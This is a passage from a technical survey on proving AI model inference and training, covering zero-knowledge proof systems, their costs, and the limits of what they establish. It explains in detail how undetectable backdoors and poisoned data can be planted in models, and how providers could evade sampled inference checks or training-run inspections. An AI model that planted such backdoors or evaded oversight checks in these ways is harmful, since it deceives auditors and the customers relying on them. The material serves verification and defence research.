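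Even a perfectly run test may not predict how a model treats its actual customers. Suppose a model approves 60% of employees and 20% of the self-employed, regardless of group. If three quarters of the applicants in both groups of the test set are employees, both groups have a 50% approval rate and the gap is zero. If only a quarter of the real applicants from group B are employees, that group's approval rate falls to 30% while group A's stays at 50%. The gap is now 20 points, even though the weights haven't changed and the proof is still valid.

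*OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) describes a way to audit the answers that a model provider gave its customers. The provider proves that its recorded decisions are fair as a whole, and the auditor demands proofs of inference for a random sample of them. The sample doesn't have to grow with the number of customers, so the method can handle networks with tens of millions of weights.

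A random sample can miss a few false records, so the auditor has to allow for them. In a log of 1,000 decisions, ten false ones would change the approval rate of a group of 400 by 2.5 percentage points if all ten were in that group. The log must also be complete, because a lender could otherwise leave out the people it treated worst. If the lender publishes a Merkle root of the log, each customer can check that the log includes their case, but this only works if enough customers check. The auditor also needs to know which group each customer belongs to, and many companies don't collect that information.

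## Proving language-model inference and what it costs, 2024 to 2026

To link an audited model to its replies, the developer needs a proof of inference for every reply, or at least for a random sample. At the start of 2024 this was not feasible for large language models, and the largest language model Chen and colleagues could handle was a compressed GPT-2. By November 2026, a single GPU could prove replies from models with 32 billion and 400 billion weights. A proof took roughly 40 to 200 times as much GPU time as running the model, depending on the system and the baseline.

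### What attention adds to the proof

Large language models are *transformers*, and most of their arithmetic is matrix products, which sumcheck handles well. The new part is *attention*, the step that lets each token draw on earlier ones. For every token, the model computes three vectors, called the query, the key and the value. It takes the dot product of the token's query with the keys of that token and every earlier one, applies softmax to these scores, and uses the resulting probabilities to average the values. In the earlier softmax example, scores of 2, 0 and 1 gave probabilities of 0.665, 0.090 and 0.245. If the values are the single numbers 10, 20 and 30, the output is 15.8.

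The first token has one attention score and the second has two, so a text of n tokens has n(n + 1)/2 in total. Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, computes a separate set of scores in each of 40 attention heads in each of 64 layers. It therefore computes about 21 billion scores for a text of 4,096 tokens and 344 billion for one of 16,384 tokens. Each score needs its own exponential, which requires a table lookup.

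zkLLM, which Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang presented in 2024, was designed around this problem. It uses sumcheck for the matrix products, a lookup argument suited to GPUs for the other functions, and a special protocol for attention. The protocol avoids the division in softmax. As in ZKML, the prover subtracts one number from every score, but here it is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials. In the example, e² + e⁰ + e¹ is about 11.1, and its logarithm is 2.41. The scores become −0.41, −2.41 and −1.41, and their exponentials are already 0.665, 0.090 and 0.245. The proof then only has to show that the results add up to 1, give or take some rounding.

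zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove inference for a 13-billion-weight model and 2,048 tokens on an A100, a data-centre GPU from 2020. The proof was under 200 kilobytes because zkLLM uses a commitment based on elliptic curves, which is compact but requires arithmetic with very large numbers.

Other researchers worked on smaller models or on other parts of the problem. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, introduced more efficient ways to express the nonlinear functions, and Solberg reports a proving time of about 22 seconds for GPT-2 on a CPU. Chen and colleagues had needed an hour for a compressed version of GPT-2, though the two figures may not cover the same number of tokens. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) uses recursion to combine proofs, as Kaizen does for training, and needs no secret setup. In 2026, DeepProve's developers set out to prove every generated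 token of a reply, whereas many earlier systems covered a single pass through the model.

### FlashProve

The team behind FlashProve includes cryptographers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, according to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta. Maverick is a *mixture of experts*, a model in which each layer contains many small networks and a router sends each token to only a few of them. It has about 400 billion weights, but each token uses only 16 billion. The prover's work depends mostly on the number of weights each token uses, although it must commit to all the weights beforehand.

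The 400 billion weights don't fit on one GPU even at 4 bits each, so the prover keeps them in the computer's main memory and loads them one layer at a time. Help Net Security reports that a computer with one 80-gigabyte GPU and about 290 gigabytes of main memory is enough. On an H100, the data-centre GPU that followed the A100, the prover handles about 110 tokens per second, in batches of 24 windows of 1,024 tokens. A batch takes nearly four minutes, so a customer waits at least that long for a proof. Exame's *Anthropic cria sistema para verificar qual IA gerou uma resposta* (2026) notes that the provider makes the proof after sending the reply, so a customer could act on a false reply before discovering the problem.

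Each proof is 18.8 megabytes. Verifying it takes 21 seconds on one processor thread and 17 seconds on 24, so adding threads saves little time.

By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token of the reply. It shows that this token is the committed model's highest-scoring continuation of the preceding text, which may be up to 1,024 tokens long, but it doesn't check how that text was produced. A provider could write a reply with a cheaper model, run the committed model once to get the last token, and produce a valid proof. An optional setting checks every token of the reply, and Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that this made no measurable difference to the speed. But that setting uses a looser test, which accepts some tokens that aren't the model's first choice. Neither setting checks random sampling, and a reply that the provider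 has cut short still verifies.

A customer who wants to know which model wrote a reply should therefore insist on the optional setting. Even then, the 1,024-token limit (about 750 English words) rules out most long documents and many hidden prompts.

### Sable

Solberg's system, Sable, proves more about each reply but doesn't hide the weights. It covers every generated token, the stopping rule, and random sampling. If sampling is off, the proof shows that no token in the vocabulary of about 152,000 scored higher than the chosen one. If sampling is on, the token probabilities divide a line into segments, and a random number determines a point on the line. The proof shows that this point lies in the chosen token's segment.

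Sable also reduces the work for attention by using a single lookup per score to check both the largest score in a row and the exponentials, which earlier systems often checked separately. The prover points to the position of the largest score, M, and then looks up M − s for every score s in a table of exponentials that has no negative inputs. For scores of 2, 0 and 1, the differences are 0, 2 and 1. If the prover claimed that M was 1, the first difference would be −1, which isn't in the table. If the prover claimed that M was 5, they would have to point to a score of 5, and there is none.

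For a mixture of experts, the proof must also show that the router picked the right expert networks. If four experts have router scores of 7, 3, 9 and 4 and each token uses two, the prover states that the lowest chosen score is 7. The proof shows that the list of chosen experts contains exactly those with a score of at least 7, and that there are two of them. A false threshold of 4 would put three experts on the list. If experts tie, the one that comes first is chosen.

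The record of one Qwen2.5-32B run on 16,384 tokens has about 600 billion field elements, which would take up 2.4 terabytes at four bytes each. The prover goes through the model twice, the second time from the output back to the input, and recomputes each layer's values when it needs them instead of storing them all.

On one RTX PRO 6000, a workstation GPU with 96 gigabytes of memory, Solberg measured these times for Qwen2.5-32B:

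- one sequence of 4,096 tokens: 92.5 seconds
- four sequences of 4,096 tokens: 253 seconds
- one sequence of 16,384 tokens: 398 seconds.

The last two runs have the same number of tokens, so attention should account for nearly all of the 145-second difference. Attention work grows with the square of the length, so a sequence four times as long needs sixteen times as much, or four times as much as the four short sequences together. Attention therefore takes about 48 seconds for the four short sequences and 193 for the long one, which agrees with Solberg's statement that it is about half the work at that length. The same calculation gives nearly four hours for 131,072 tokens, a length that many commercial models accept, and attention takes almost nine tenths of that time. The proof for 16,384 tokens already uses 72 gigabytes of the GPU's memory, so longer texts would also need a different design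 or more hardware. Solberg notes that models in which most layers look back only a limited distance would avoid most of the attention scores.

Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens is 141 megabytes, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core. That is acceptable for an auditor but not for a chat application. A second proof, showing that the first one verifies, would be much smaller. Most of the verifier's work is hashing, and Solberg has cut the number of hash operations from 17.8 million to 4.2 million. He measured a proving time of 2.8 microseconds per hash, so proving that all 4.2 million satisfy their equations would take about 12 seconds. He has built only this part of the second proof and has not measured the commitment it would need.

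### The price of exactness

Both systems prove that a reply came from an integer version of the model, which doesn't behave exactly like the original. Solberg compared the two versions on WikiText-2, a standard set of Wikipedia articles. With Qwen2.5-32B, the two versions ranked the same token first at 86.3% of positions. The integer version's perplexity (the exponential of its average loss per token, so lower is better) was 8.3% higher than that of the 16-bit original. The perplexity of an ordinary 8-bit floating-point version (FP8) was only 0.7% higher than the original's.

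About a third of Sable's gap comes from storing the queries and keys in 8 bits. Using 12 bits would remove that third but take an estimated 30% to 68% more proving time. For two newer Qwen3 models, Solberg divided the available precision better between queries and keys, which removed 23% and 53% of the gap without any extra proving. Better calibration may therefore reduce the losses, although he hasn't found what causes the rest of the gap on Qwen2.5.

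Integer models can also fail outright on an unusual input, when an intermediate value falls outside the range for which the designer defined the next step. The prover then can't produce a proof. Solberg looked for such failures in 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text and in 160 sequences designed to cause them, such as random bytes or one token repeated 4,096 times, and found none. An earlier version had failed on nine rare tokens when they came first in a prompt. He acknowledges that somebody who knows the weights could still search for a prompt that causes a failure.

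FlashProve's developers report differences of the same kind. Its top token differs from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions on one set of Wikipedia text and 9.4% on another, according to Solberg, and the developers ran no tests on exam questions or other tasks. Small differences add up over a reply. If every position were independent, a 100-token reply would match throughout once in 1,100 tries at the lower rate and once in 19,000 at the higher. Replies are usually easier to predict than Wikipedia text, so the real chance may be better.

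The developers also compared 192 replies generated by ordinary floating-point software with the integer model's first choices. Ticong reports that none matched at every position. Such mismatches can occur without anybody substituting a model, so a provider can't keep its current serving software and add strict proofs afterwards. It has to serve the integer model or accept a looser test that would also let through some replies from a slightly different model.

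Serving the integer model is feasible. Solberg wrote software that computes Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B exactly and compared it with the serving engine SGLang on the same GPU, using prompts of 4,096 tokens and replies of 512 tokens.

| Version of the model | One request: tokens per second | 32 requests: tokens per second | 32 requests: time to first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sable's integer version | 27.5 | 428.5 | 38.8 s |
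| FP8, SGLang | 25.3 | 542.0 | 14.6 s |
| 16-bit, SGLang | 21.0 | 269.7 | 23.2 s |

The integer version is slightly faster than FP8 when handling one request at a time. With 32 at a time, it takes 2.7 times as long as FP8 to process the prompts and generates text at 79% of the speed. Switching to it would slow down all of a provider's replies under that load, including those that nobody asks the provider to prove.

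### Proving samples of the original computation

In FlashProve-Next, described in a preprint by Song, the provider serves the model in its usual floating-point format instead of using an integer model. Added software records the inputs and outputs of each block of computation. After the model replies, the prover commits to this record and proves that randomly chosen blocks are correct to within a rounding error.

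For example, suppose a block multiplies its inputs by 1 and −2 and adds the results. The recorded inputs are 2.01 and 3.00, and the recorded output is −4.00. The exact answer is −3.99, so if rounding could account for an error of up to 0.02, the block passes. The check on the next block starts from the recorded −4.00, not from the exact value, so errors don't build up from layer to layer and the tolerance can stay small.

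Song found no false rejections in 1.85 million matrix-product blocks from five models, but the test is too small to confirm his target of at most one failed proof in 2²⁰ replies. It shows with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1 in 600,000 blocks fail, so a reply with 315 samples could still fail about once in 2,000. Meeting the target therefore depends on his mathematical bounds for each operation and on whether the GPU software stays within them.

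The default thresholds tolerate bad computation up to just under half of the total, and they also let a provider replace just under half of the tokens in every reply. Song argues that realistic cheating is much cruder. A provider that routes a request to a cheaper model gets every block wrong. A provider that quantizes all the matrix products gets 68% of the computation wrong by direct measurement, and all of it wrong under his final rule, which also counts later work that depends on a bad block.

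Some forms of cheating save a lot of work and still pass the check. In one, which Song calls prefix collapse, the provider sets the prompt's stored values to zero above the sixth of 80 layers. Later layers compute zeros from zeros, and each of those blocks is correct. Song estimates that this could save about 70% of the work of processing the prompt, while only about 4% of the computation would count as bad. He leaves it outside the guarantee because a provider would need special software whose only purpose was to defeat the check. That is a weak reason to exclude it, since a provider willing to cheat customers could presumably write the software. The damage to the replies might be a better deterrent, but nobody has measured it.

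Dropping attention scores that are too small to matter is harder to rule out, because it changes the outputs by less than ordinary rounding does. Song found that it could save 34% to 55% of the computation on texts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. Recording one more value for each row of scores reduced the possible savings to between 19% and 37%.

Song's measured proofs are also for small models. A proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds of GPU time with 153 samples, which is enough if the random seed comes from an outside source. On a model with 4 billion weights, he seems to have tested only six samples. A proof for a model with 30 billion weights took 1.5 seconds, but it covered only part of the full statement, and the verifier could see the weights involved. Sampling should help more with larger models, because the prover works only on the sampled parts, but Song hasn't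 yet shown this with a complete proof.

A method from March 2026 gives up still more certainty for much faster proving. The prover commits to the whole trace with a Merkle tree. The verifier picks a random number in the output, and the prover opens it along with the numbers the model computed it from. The verifier checks that calculation, picks one of those inputs at random, and repeats the process until reaching the prompt. Proving a few such paths takes milliseconds instead of minutes. The proofs are moderately larger, since checking one number may require a row of thousands of weights.

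A path will nearly always miss a single false number, but it is much more likely to expose a substituted model, whose trace should disagree with the committed weights in many places. The method was tested on an image classifier and on Llama-2-7B, and its security argument assumes that models which behave differently also have clearly different traces. Even if each check had only a 1% chance of catching a substitution, a provider who substituted the model on every request would have a 95% chance of being caught within 300 checks. The method therefore suits providers who answer many requests and would lose a deposit or a contract if caught. It gives much less protection to a customer who depends on one particular reply, and the opened numbers would reveal parts of a closed model unless the prover hid them in some other way.

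### Comparing the costs

The table lists the main systems for which figures are available. The last column shows the proving time divided by the number of tokens and by the number of weights each token uses. A picosecond (ps) is a trillionth of a second.

| System | Model | Hardware | What one proof covers | Hides weights | Proving time | Time per active weight and token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
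| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | A100 | One pass over 2,048 tokens | Yes | 803 s | 30 ps |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | CPU | Inference with GPT-2 | Yes | 22 s | Unknown |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 16 billion active | H100 | One token after up to 1,024 others | Yes | 9.2 s, in batches of 24 | 0.56 ps |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | RTX PRO 6000 | A whole reply and its prompt, 4,096 tokens | No | 92.5 s | 0.7 ps |
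| Sable | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 3 billion active | RTX PRO 6000 | A whole reply and its prompt, 4,096 tokens | No | 84.7 s | About 6 ps |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B | RTX 6000D | 153 random samples of a run | Yes | 450 s | Unknown |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | H100 | Unspecified | Claimed | 53 tokens per second | 0.6 ps |

The proofs cover different statements and ran on different hardware, so the rows aren't a ranking. The last column also depends on the model. In the two Sable rows, Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about a tenth as many weights per token as Qwen2.5-32B, but its proof takes nearly as long because much of the proving work doesn't depend on the number of active weights.

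The start-up Attestable announced $20 million of funding in August 2026. Its figures come from its own early tests. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports a limit of 16,000 tokens and matrix products in integer arithmetic. Attestable hasn't named its proof system, so outsiders can't check its figures. Its reported speed per weight and token is close to that of FlashProve and Sable, which makes the speed plausible but doesn't confirm it.

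The published overheads also use different baselines. FlashProve's figure, about 72 to 94 times the GPU time, is relative to processing the same text as a prompt with the serving engine vLLM in FP8 on eight H100s. Sable's figure, 41 to 50 times, is relative to running the same tokens on Solberg's own integer engine. That engine takes 1.24 seconds to reach the first token after a 4,096-token prompt. Sable's proving time of 92.5 seconds is 75 times that, so his baseline presumably includes some slower token-by-token generation. SGLang processes the same prompt with the FP8 model in 0.46 seconds. By FlashProve's method, Sable's overhead is about 200 times for a single sequence and 140 times for a batch of four.

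Prompt processing is a strict baseline because GPUs process input tokens much faster than they generate output tokens. In Solberg's serving test, each request had a 4,096-token prompt and a 512-token reply, and the FP8 model used about 1.4 seconds of GPU time per request. Proving all 4,608 tokens at Sable's batched speed would take about 71 seconds, or 50 times as long. This comparison is the most useful of the three for a provider setting prices. Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents, or about $16 per million tokens.

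Proving time has fallen quickly. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* still described zero-knowledge checks as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference, based on zkLLM. By a rough calculation, an A100 doing 150 trillion useful operations per second would process zkLLM's 2,048 tokens in about 0.35 seconds, so proving them took about 2,300 times as long. Between zkLLM and FlashProve, proving time per active weight and token fell by a factor of 54, but the overhead relative to ordinary inference fell by a factor of only about 25 to 30, because newer GPUs also run models faster. Further refinements to the prover may yield less, since the next improvement that Solberg considers for his sumcheck would save an estimated 2% to 4%, while designing models to be easy to prove could save much more.

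### Estimates for frontier models

FlashProve's 0.56 picoseconds per active weight and token give a rough estimate for larger models. For a request of 10,000 tokens to a model with 100 billion active weights, proving would take

10⁴ × 10¹¹ × 0.56 × 10⁻¹² = 560 seconds

on one H100. This assumes that the time grows in proportion to both tokens and weights. It is probably too low for such a long text, because FlashProve's measurements stop at 1,024 tokens, where attention is still a small part of the work. Newer hardware or better software would reduce it.

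A provider that handled a trillion tokens a day with this model would need about 650,000 H100s to prove them all, or 6,500 to prove a random 1%. A single customer needs far fewer proofs. Kang and colleagues suggested 366 random checks, which limit false replies to about 1% with 95% confidence and would take 57 GPU-hours. A business that spends millions of dollars a year on an AI service could afford that regularly. Proving every reply makes sense only when each one is worth much more than the computation that produced it.

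Proving training is much further from being practical. Inference takes about two arithmetic operations per active weight and token, so FlashProve takes about 0.28 picoseconds per operation. At that rate, a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would take 1.4 × 10¹⁴ seconds to prove, or about 4.4 million years on one H100. Even with a million GPUs, the proof would take more than four years. The estimate assumes that gradients take no longer to prove per operation than inference, that joining the steps adds no time, and that a model trains equally well in integer arithmetic.

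If an H100 does 400 trillion useful operations per second during training, the run takes about 40,000 GPU-years, and proving it would take about 110 times as much GPU time. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate only 14 times as much, but their estimate relies on floating-point circuits that nobody has built. Even at 14 times, proving this run would take 560,000 GPU-years.

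## What a valid proof does and does not establish

Suppose a customer asks a model whether a medicine is safe to take with alcohol. The model answers "Yes", and the provider supplies a proof that covers every token. If the proof verifies and the proof system is sound, the customer knows that the committed weights, run through the stated integer function on this prompt, give this answer. The customer may want to draw several other conclusions that the proof doesn't support.

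| Conclusion | Why it doesn't follow | What could support it |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is true, or the model is safe | A model can compute a harmful answer correctly | Checking the answer, or testing the model |
| The model would answer a rephrased question the same way | The proof covers one input | Tests on many inputs |
| The provider ran no other model | The proof shows only that the provider holds a valid trace | Trusted hardware or inspection of the servers |
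| Hidden documents and search results are genuine | The provider supplies them | Signatures from their sources, though a signed page can still be wrong |

Song states that his proofs show that a provider has a valid trace, not which GPU computed what. He argues that a provider can't save money by exploiting this limit, because recomputing the trace takes at least as much work as honest inference. But the proofs don't show whether the provider also sent the prompt to another model, which matters to customers concerned about privacy. They also don't cover text written by other models, such as summaries of hidden reasoning, unless the provider commits to those models separately.

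Song's thresholds also tolerate some altered tokens. In a long answer about medicines, changing "unsafe" to "safe" could be enough to hurt somebody.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

An auditor can test the committed model on many more inputs, but some hidden behaviour would remain undetected after any practical amount of testing. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires a company to train a model for loan decisions. The company plants a *backdoor* that lets anyone with the secret key get an application approved by changing it very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the loan amount. The model treats ordinary applications normally, so its accuracy on test data looks fine.

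One backdoor construction works for any model. It uses a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the public key can check. The company adds a signature check to the finished network. If some unimportant digits of an application form a valid signature, the network gives the answer the company wants, and otherwise it gives the original answer. Without the secret key, finding even one input on which the original and altered networks differ would take an infeasible amount of computation. Seeing other people's doctored applications doesn't help anyone make a new one. The backdoor is guaranteed to stay hidden only from auditors who are limited to sending queries, since one who reads the weights might recognise the added check.

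Another construction withstands an auditor who has the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. It applies to *random Fourier features*, a method in which the network has one hidden layer with random weights and training adjusts only the output layer. Each hidden unit computes

cos(2π(g·x + b)),

where x is the input, g is a random vector and b is a random number. The company picks a secret vector s and draws each g so that g·s is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses its sign.

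For example, suppose two hidden units give 0.6 and −0.3, and training has assigned them output weights of 2 and 1. The score is 2 × 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.9, and the model approves the loan. After someone adds s, the units give −0.6 and 0.3, the score is −0.9, and the model refuses the loan. The reversal works for any output weights training produces, so the company can train honestly on the bank's own data.

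To detect the backdoor, an auditor would have to distinguish these vectors from ordinary random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can do so if a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors is hard. The evidence that it is hard comes from lattice problems, which cryptographers already use as a basis for encryption. Goldwasser and colleagues also give a similar construction for a network with one hidden layer of random ReLU units. This one relies on the difficulty of finding a hidden sparse pattern in noisy data. Both results cover only shallow networks, and whether they extend to other popular training methods remains open.

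### What a proof of honest training would rule out

A proof of training would expose the added signature check, because the agreed algorithm would not have produced those weights. But in the construction with random Fourier features, the company runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, so a proof of training that lets the prover choose these numbers would still be valid.

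As with a biased seed, the verifier can supply the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues also suggest that the prover could prove that it sampled them correctly, or that several servers could generate them jointly, as long as at least one is honest. Generating the numbers from a short seed with a public hash function would also make this particular backdoor very hard to plant. If each hidden unit has a one in ten chance of suiting a given secret vector, the prover would need about 10¹⁰⁰ attempts to find a seed that works for a network with 100 units.

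Verified training protects against backdoors only when the company training the model supplies just the computing power. If the company also chooses the data, it can plant a backdoor there. For example, it could add a few hundred invented loan applicants who all asked for amounts ending in 37 and all repaid their loans. Honest training on this data would teach the model to favour such applications, and the proof of training would still be valid.

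Poisoned data seems to give the attacker less protection than rigged random numbers. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can influence training only through the labels on the examples. If the attacker uses 1,000 labelled examples to teach the model which inputs are triggers, an auditor with 1,000 labelled examples of his own can run the same training procedure and expect a model that recognises triggers about as well as the backdoored one. If no efficient algorithm can learn from examples which inputs are triggers, the attacker's training will fail too.

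Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the trigger depended on a single secret position in the input, the attacker's success and the auditor's reconstruction improved together. When it depended on a random key that made the rule hard to learn, both stayed at chance.

The argument requires that the architecture, settings, starting weights and random numbers don't depend on the trigger. A proof of training can enforce this if the verifier fixes all four, which would prevent the attacker from using the methods that make a backdoor cryptographically undetectable. But the auditor still needs labelled triggers, which Kaneko says usually come from deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave or from investigations after an incident. An auditor who has never seen a trigger may miss the backdoor. The result also doesn't cover attackers who tailor the poisoned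 inputs to the trigger, rather than only the labels.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A bank could instead try to disable any backdoor in the model. Training the model a little further may not work, because Goldwasser and colleagues show that their signature backdoor can survive it. Adding random noise to each input can destroy the slight change that activates a backdoor, but the bank has to know roughly how large that change is. An attacker who knows how much noise the bank adds can use a larger change, and adding enough noise to defeat that could make the model useless.

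Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan, with Jonathan Shafer and Neekon Vafa, later found a way to remove some backdoors without detecting them when the correct answers follow a simple mathematical pattern. Suppose the correct answer is always 3x and a user wants the answer for x = 2. The user picks a random number, say 5, and asks the model for the answers at 2 + 5 = 7 and at 5. The model returns 21 and 15, and the user subtracts to get 6, the correct answer for x = 2. The model never receives the original input, so a trigger hidden in it has no effect. The proofs cover patterns such as linear and polynomial functions, but the correct answers to most questions people ask a language model follow no such pattern.

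### The 2025 attack on Fiat–Shamir

Sometimes a verifier accepts a proof of a false statement. *How to Prove False Statements* (Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov, 2025) describes an attack on a standard GKR-based proof system made non-interactive with the Fiat–Shamir method. The attack uses a program constructed so that a cheating prover can produce an accepted proof of a false output. An attacker can construct such a program for any hash function the system's designer chooses, without breaking the hash function.

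In GKR, the prover commits to the secret input and claims an output. The verifier then compares the claimed output with the program's real output at a random point r. The comparison works because the program can't depend on r. With Fiat–Shamir, however, r is a hash of the prover's messages, and a program can compute a hash. A simplified version of their program does the following:

1. It takes a secret input w.
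2. It computes the prover's commitment to w, and from that the challenge r that the hash will produce.
3. It outputs the two numbers −r and 1 − r.

The prover claims that the output is (0, 0). This is false for every w, because −r and 1 − r can't both be zero. But the multilinear extension of the real output at r is

(1 − r)·(−r) + r·(1 − r) = 0,

which is also the value for (0, 0). Modulo 101 with r = 10, the real output is (91, 92), and −9 × 91 + 10 × 92 = 101, or 0. The verifier sees no difference at the only point it checks, and the prover can complete the rest of the proof honestly.

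Khovratovich and colleagues extended the attack to any program and any desired output. They rewrite the program so that it computes the same function but lets a prover produce an accepted proof of the false output. Security therefore depends on the program's code as well as the function it computes.

In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, the security expert Schneier calls the result exciting in theory but doesn't expect practical attacks from it, because the programs involved are still highly contrived. An ordinary neural network doesn't compute the hash of its own proof. A provider who could choose the program might add that step, so customers should get the description of the computation from someone they trust. If the provider chooses only the weights, the network itself would have to compute the hash. In a system like Sable, the prover also commits to the intermediate values,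 so the network would have to hash a record that includes the hashing itself. That appears to block this version of the attack but doesn't rule out others.

The proposed fixes keep the program from computing the hash, either by limiting the program's depth or by choosing a hash function that needs more depth than the program has. Recursive proofs, such as Kaizen's, can't easily use these fixes because a circuit that verifies an earlier proof has to compute that proof's challenges. Designers of such systems can still restrict which programs a prover may use.

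### Bugs in circuits and verifiers

Ordinary programming mistakes are a more immediate danger than contrived programs. In 2024, Stefanos Chaliasos and colleagues analysed 141 vulnerabilities in real SNARK systems. About 96% of the circuit vulnerabilities came from missing constraints. The missing range check in the earlier rounding example, which let a prover claim a quotient of 5,651 instead of 22, is one such bug.

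Verifiers can also implement Fiat–Shamir incorrectly. In 2022 the security company Trail of Bits disclosed a class of bugs it named Frozen Heart, which let users forge proofs in several implementations. One common mistake is to leave part of the public statement out of the hash. For example, a hash can replace the verifier's random choice of x in Freivalds' check with the earlier matrices A and B. The hash must cover the claimed product C so that the prover can't know x until she has fixed C. If the programmer leaves C out, the prover can compute x = (1, 10) first and then choose a false C that passes the check. The true second row, (43, 50), gives 43 + 10 × 50 = 543. The false row (33, 51) also gives 33 + 10 × 51 = 543, so the verifier accepts it.

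For machine-learning provers, much of the evidence comes from their own developers. Song found that a provider could feed zeros into a sampled computation. Multiplying zeros by any weights correctly gives zeros, so the block passes although the provider has done no useful work. Song says his rule about later work that depends on a bad block closes this loophole, but he also lists padding with zeros among the attacks outside the guarantee, so the rule may not catch every version. His verifier rejected all 14 kinds of cheating he tried, which is useful testing but can't reveal attacks he didn't think of.

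### What machine-checked proofs add

Help Net Security reports that FlashProve's developers proved the protocol's completeness, soundness and zero knowledge in Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. They also wrote a verifier in Lean and proved that it accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. This verifier is slow, so customers would normally use a faster one written in C++. The two verifiers gave the same result on every test proof, but the Lean guarantees don't extend to the C++ code. Running the Lean verifier as well would be sensible for a disputed reply.

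Machine checking finds mistakes that human readers miss. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes an error in 30 pages of the company's own mathematics. The company had claimed that a protocol was perfectly zero-knowledge, meaning that simulated conversations have exactly the same distribution as real ones. The formal proof showed that the two distributions were extremely close but not identical.

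Lean doesn't check whether a theorem means what its readers think it means. If the formal definition of the model left out a layer, Lean would accept a correct theorem about the wrong model. People therefore have to compare the formal definitions with the paper, and FlashProve includes an interactive viewer to help them do so. FlashProve's developers don't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system. According to Infobae, Anthropic's model Claude helped optimize the system, so the company included statements that people can audit.

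A theorem also depends on its assumptions. A Lean proof that treats the hash as a random function would still be correct after the attack by Khovratovich and colleagues, because real hash functions don't meet that assumption. The number of theorems is a poor measure of how much of a system has been verified. Song's system has 696 machine-checked declarations, but part of the zero-knowledge proof for his newer prover is still missing.

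FlashProve's prover has not been formally verified, which matters more to the provider than to customers. A bug in the prover can't make a correct verifier accept false statements, because soundness holds even if the prover runs an arbitrary program. But a bug that reused random masks could leak the weights, and other bugs could stop an honest provider from producing proofs.

Other teams are trying to connect the mathematics to the running code. Nethermind's *proof of concept formal verification of sp1 zk chips* describes software that extracts the constraints from SP1, a general-purpose proof system, and translates them into Lean. Nethermind then proved the addition and subtraction circuit correct. Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, translate production Rust code into Lean and use AI systems to prove that it meets a formal specification.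 This approach might suit Song's verifier, which is in Rust. FlashProve's C++ verifier would need different tools or a rewrite.

### Side channels

A zero-knowledge guarantee covers the contents of a proof but not how long the provider takes to produce it, so even a correct proof can leak secrets through timing. In 2020, Florian Tramèr, Dan Boneh and Kenneth Paterson found that the time to generate a proof for the cryptocurrency Zcash depended on the secret transaction amount. A model prover could leak in a similar way if it skips zeros or if its speed depends on which experts the router selects. FlashProve doesn't yet address this timing leak.

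Song requires that a proof's size, arrival time and place in the queue not depend on secrets. Sharing a batch creates a further risk. FlashProve proves 24 requests together, so a customer who sent 23 of them might learn something about the other one from the total time.

Failed proofs can leak information even if they are very rare. Suppose one possible set of weights makes the prover fail on one request in a million, and another set never does. If the provider uses the first set, the customer has a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure in three million requests.

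A provider could reduce the timing leak by releasing every proof after a fixed delay. If batches normally take just under four minutes, it could wait until five minutes had passed. This would hide timing differences under five minutes but make the wait longer. A batch that took six minutes would still reveal that something unusual had happened.

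## Proposals to use proofs in audits, regulation and treaties, 2023 to 2026

A government that wants to restrict dangerous training runs may not know that a run took place, whereas a customer who wants a proof knows which reply to ask about. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) designed a system for finding such runs, based on nuclear inspections. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind introduced in 2022.) Governments could use the system to check whether companies or other governments follow rules on large training runs, such as a cap on computation or a ban on certain data.

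### Snapshots, transcripts and a chip registry

Shavit's system has three parts:

1. At random moments, software built into each data-centre chip pauses the computation and stores a hash of the model weights in that chip's memory. The owner keeps a copy of the weights themselves.
2. The developer keeps a *training transcript* of every run, with the data in order, the settings, the random seed and regular checkpoints. For every hash that an inspector finds on a chip, she must supply the transcript of the run that produced it.
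3. Governments track chips from the factory to their owners, so that inspectors know which chips exist and can pick some at random.

A developer who knew when the next snapshot was due could load harmless weights just before it. The inspections have to be physical because an owner with unlimited access to a chip can probably defeat its protections, but most ways of doing so damage the chip, and an inspector would notice the damage.

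The number of inspections follows from a short calculation. Let H be the permitted number of operations, a the number one chip performs per day, C the number of chips the developer owns, and T the length of the run in days. The run occupies at least H/(aT) chips. If each chip saves f snapshots per day on average, the chance that it saves at least one in a monitoring period of T_m days is 1 − e^(−f·T_m). A randomly picked chip therefore holds evidence of the run with probability

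x = H/(aTC) · (1 − e^(−f·T_m)).

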